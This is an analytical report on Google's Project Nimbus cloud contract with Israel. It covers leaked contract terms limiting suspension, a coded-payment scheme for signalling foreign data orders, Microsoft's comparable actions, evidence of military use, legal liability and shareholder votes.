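In December 2024, a Google spokesperson told the New York Times that the company was proud of its many public-sector customers and followed "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", which included compliance with its AI principles, according to Deccan Herald's reprint. The process may well have been consistent, but Google sold the Israeli military tools that it had withheld from sensitive customers elsewhere. The statement leaves out what Google did with the warnings that the process produced.

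In May 2025, The Intercept asked Google how much it could see of Israel's use of Nimbus and what control it had. Google answered none of the questions and only repeated its statement from December 2024. BSR did not respond.

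## Whether Google could suspend the service, and its legal exposure

Soon after the contract was awarded in 2021, reporters asked a lawyer from Israel's Finance Ministry whether Google could cut off service to Israel. He said the tender did not allow it, as The Intercept recounted in May 2025. But according to Deccan Herald's reprint of the New York Times article, Israel had told Google that it could suspend customers who broke its rules. In October 2025, leaked Finance Ministry papers strongly supported the lawyer's answer.

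### The ban on restricting Israel's use

+972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported jointly on the leaked papers, and the Indian news site The Wire republished +972's article. According to their reporting, the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the companies change their policies or the use breaches their terms. A company that restricted use would face legal action for breach of contract and heavy financial penalties. +972's article does not quote the clause or give the size of the penalties.

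Israeli officials had considered that a foreign court might order a company to cut off the service, or that employees and shareholders might push the company to do so. They were especially worried that campaigners would sue in European countries. In one document, they described the danger of a company concluding that a customer was harming it and no longer selling to that customer.

The contract does place some limits on Israel. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the companies' technology. This fits the exception for "applicable law" that Google's staff noted in January 2021. In a memo from several months after the signing, Israeli officials wrote that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract's. The officials took this as a sign that the companies "understand the sensitivities of the Israeli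 government".

### Reconciling the accounts

Distinguishing suspension from termination resolves part of the conflict. Nimbus has many customers, and Google could in principle suspend one agency's account for spreading malicious software while still serving the rest. The Finance Ministry's lawyer was answering a question about ending the service entirely. But this distinction does not reconcile the Times's finding with the October 2025 report, because a ban on restricting Israel's use would rule out most suspensions too.

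According to the Times, Israel told Google about the right to suspend during negotiations, but the leaked Finance Ministry papers include a finalized version of the contract. Israel could have offered the right and later withdrawn it.

Alternatively, the contract may contain both a right to suspend and a ban on restricting use. Google's staff wrote in the post-award report that Israel's requirements were "extensive and often ambiguous". If they conflicted with Google's terms, the reading "most advantageous to the customer" would prevail. Google would then formally have a right to suspend the service but could exercise that right only where Israel's requirements allowed, perhaps when an agency broke Israeli law or resold the service. This seems the most likely explanation because it is consistent with all the sources. It would also let Google keep telling reporters that the Acceptable Use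 Policy governs Nimbus.

Only the unpublished terms can settle the matter. They would show whether the ban has exceptions (for an attack spreading from an Israeli account, for example), who decides whether an agency has broken Israeli law, and whether Google accepted the same wording as Amazon.

Google may also be unable to wait for the contract to expire. In the post-award report, its staff wrote that Israel could extend the contract to 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". The initial seven years end in 2028, and a full extension would run to 2044. The wording suggests that Google has some way out, but the published excerpts do not include the conditions. If Google may decline an extension, 2028 is probably its easiest chance to leave.

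### The coded payments

The leaked papers also describe a way for the companies to warn Israel about secret orders for its data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can make a US cloud company hand over data it stores abroad. Courts and agencies often forbid the company to tell the customer.

In such cases, the contract requires the company to pay Israel "special compensation" within 24 hours of the data transfer. The amount is the telephone dialling code of the country that received the data, followed by zeros to make four digits. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for an American order (+1) and 3,900 for an Italian one (+39). If a company concludes that the gag order prevents it from signalling even the country, it must pay 100,000 shekels.

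Legal experts, including former US prosecutors, told The Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and that the payments could violate a company's duty to keep a subpoena secret. Other experts thought it might comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials themselves noted that their demands "might collide" with American law, and that a company would then have to choose between violating the contract and violating its legal obligations. The Finance Ministry nevertheless called the suggestion that Israel compels companies to break the law "baseless".

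Google's spokesperson called the idea that the company would evade its legal obligations in the United States or any other country "categorically wrong". Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it had no processes for circumventing its confidentiality obligations. Neither company answered when asked whether it had ever used the code.

The headline of Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* overstates the evidence. The papers describe an obligation to send the payments but do not show that either company has sent one.

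### What Microsoft did

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender, reportedly in part because Google and Amazon were willing to accept these conditions. Microsoft supplies the Israeli government and military under separate contracts. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that its standard terms prohibited such use and that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations.

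On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, not the customer's files. They found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not see under its privacy commitments.

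The Microsoft episode weakens the argument that cloud providers can't act because they can't see their customers' data. Google, too, has billing records and internal messages that it could compare with press reports. But Microsoft was free to enforce its terms. If the leaked papers describe Google's contract correctly, Google would face heavy penalties for doing the same.

Microsoft's action was also limited, since it disabled only specified subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, so the decision may have deprived the military of a supplier without ending the surveillance. EFF welcomed Microsoft's step and wrote again to Google and Amazon, but neither gave a substantive reply.

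### What is known of actual use

The most detailed evidence of surveillance on a Nimbus supplier's cloud concerns Amazon. On 16 November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarised a Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and military sources. An IDF department known as Rolling Stone, which keeps a large database of Palestinians' photographs, notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024. It wanted to use Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, for a facial recognition project. The photographs went to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv.

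The military reportedly used Amazon's Rekognition early in the war to identify hostages and people it suspected of terrorism. Amazon replied that it had no "visibility" into the workloads its customers run, and the IDF said that it does not comment on contracts or services related to operational needs. In January 2021, Google's staff had predicted that their company would also lack this visibility, but nothing in the account links Google to the photographs.

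The evidence about Google mostly concerns access to AI tools and technical support. Some retellings of The Washington Post's January 2025 report on that access overstated how much it contradicted Google's public position. Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Worked Directly With Israel's Military On AI Tools* quotes The Verge as reporting that Google had told the public it worked only with civilian ministries. Google's standard statement referred to "Israeli government ministries", which include the Ministry of Defense, although the examples Google gave were civilian.

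The whistleblower complaint about Gemini and aerial video is more detailed, but it links the footage to operations in Gaza without giving specific evidence. The Jerusalem Post reported in February 2026 that the name on the support request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company that the complaint describes as a military contractor. The former Google employee who filed the complaint also alleges that a second Google staff member, copied on the exchange, worked on the IDF's cloud account. Anyone can file a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and a filing does not automatically lead to an investigation.

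A commander in the army's computing unit said that the big technology companies' services had given Israel "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza, according to +972. Israeli security sources told the magazine that the army had made extensive use of infrastructure set up through Nimbus, including the data centres that Google and Amazon built. These accounts are good evidence that Nimbus had a military role during the war, but they don't distinguish between the two suppliers, so they don't show that Google supplied any particular part of what the army used.

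### Knowledge, foreseeability and contribution

Under international law, only states have binding human rights obligations. A case against Google or its executives would therefore have to show that they helped someone else commit a crime or a civil wrong. Lawyers told The Intercept that the outcome would depend on how much Google knew about the use of its products, how foreseeable the crimes were, and how directly the products contributed to them.

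The January 2021 assessment would most help a plaintiff show that the risk of abuses was foreseeable. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said that its existence and language suggest "at least the awareness of the likelihood of violations". León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the Asser Institute lawyer who read parts of it, said that a civil plaintiff might have a case if they could show that Google "knew or should have known" of the risk that its software would serve serious abuses. Under that standard, it would be a poor defence for Google to say that it hadn't checked how its software was used, particularly since its staff had predicted that they would be unable to check. Google could reply that anyone selling to an army could foresee such a general risk, and that it never knew of a particular crime.

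Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal organisation in Berlin, argued that a company must respond as the risk of misuse grows or face greater legal exposure. On this view, Google's conduct after October 2023 matters as well as its decision to sign. A further warning came on 19 July 2024 (The Intercept misdates it to October), when the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territories was unlawful. The opinion is not binding and addresses states rather than companies, but Kalpouzos said that lawyers generally treat such opinions as authoritative.

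A plaintiff would have the most trouble proving that Google contributed to an unlawful act. No public evidence ties a Google service to a specific one, and The Intercept found essentially no precedent on whether supplying software to a military that commits atrocities makes the supplier complicit. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction in Gaza and the West Bank, but it tries individuals, not companies. Under its treaty, a person who aids a crime must also have acted for the purpose of facilitating it, which would be hard to prove against an executive who wanted to win a cloud contract.

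Lafarge, a French cement company, pleaded guilty in the United States over its business in territory held by the Islamic State in Syria. That case concerned support for designated terrorist organisations, so it would do little to support a case against a company that sold services to a government.

### The obstacles in American courts

When The Intercept published its article in May 2025, plaintiffs could still hope to use the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' claims for violations of international law. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) largely ended that hope. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement, had accused Cisco of developing surveillance technology that allowed the Chinese government to identify and apprehend them. Their claim resembled one that Palestinians might bring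 against Google, but was arguably stronger, since Cisco had allegedly developed the surveillance technology itself, while Google sells general-purpose tools.

On 23 June 2026, a majority of six US Supreme Court justices held that courts may not create new causes of action under the Alien Tort Statute, so nobody can sue a company under it for aiding and abetting. The Court also ruled out such claims under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against a person who "subjects" another to torture. The Court held that this word does not cover people who only assist the torturer. Earlier decisions had barred Alien Tort Statute claims over violations abroad and held that general corporate activity in the United States was not enough to make a claim domestic.

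*Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concluded that the Court had largely ended this form of liability. Other kinds of claim remain possible. The whistleblower's complaint relies on securities law, alleging that Google misled investors and regulators about its AI policies. In Europe, due diligence laws can require companies to find and address human rights violations in their supply chains, and courts may intervene if they don't.

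### Google's voluntary commitments

Google says it follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these voluntary standards, a company should assess its effects on human rights, act on what it finds, track the results and report them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz said that Google's acknowledged inability to check periodically how Israel uses the service "flies against the whole idea of due diligence".

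The title of the Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* is too sweeping, because Google did hire BSR to vet the deal. The article is more convincing when it says a company should carry out later checks, especially when conditions on the ground change, as they did after October 2023. Under the commentary to the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot influence a harmful business partner should consider ending the relationship. A contract that penalises suspension and limits Google's ability to leave makes that very difficult.

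In 2025, shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, proposed an independent report on how the company determines whether customers' military, surveillance or censorship uses contribute to human rights harms in conflict areas. The proposal cited Nimbus as one of several examples. The board opposed it in Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), arguing that existing oversight was effective and citing the Guiding Principles and Google's AI Principles.

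Google created the AI Principles after employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. It removed the bans on weapons and surveillance two months before the board published its statement. Google said it needed to help democratically elected governments keep up with the use of AI around the world. The revised principles still refer to international law and human rights, but the version the board relied on no longer contained the bans most relevant to Nimbus. The old version still applied in July 2024, when the exchange in the whistleblower's complaint took place.

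The proposal failed on 6 June 2025, with 562 million votes in favour (about 4.5%) and 11.9 billion against, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025). A year later, Zevin Asset Management (2026) urged shareholders to vote for a related proposal asking Alphabet to report on the risks from gaps in its oversight of customer and user data. The text, which the investor network PRI reproduces, criticises Google for "accepting alert mechanisms" and limits on its power to restrict government use. It treats the October 2025 leak as proof of what Google agreed to, although Google has never confirmed that.

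The 2026 proposal received about 6% of the vote. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 52.7% of the voting power through shares that carry ten votes each, so outside investors cannot outvote them. But *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, estimates that support would have been only 18.5% without those shares, which means most outside investors did not back the proposal either.

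In October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).
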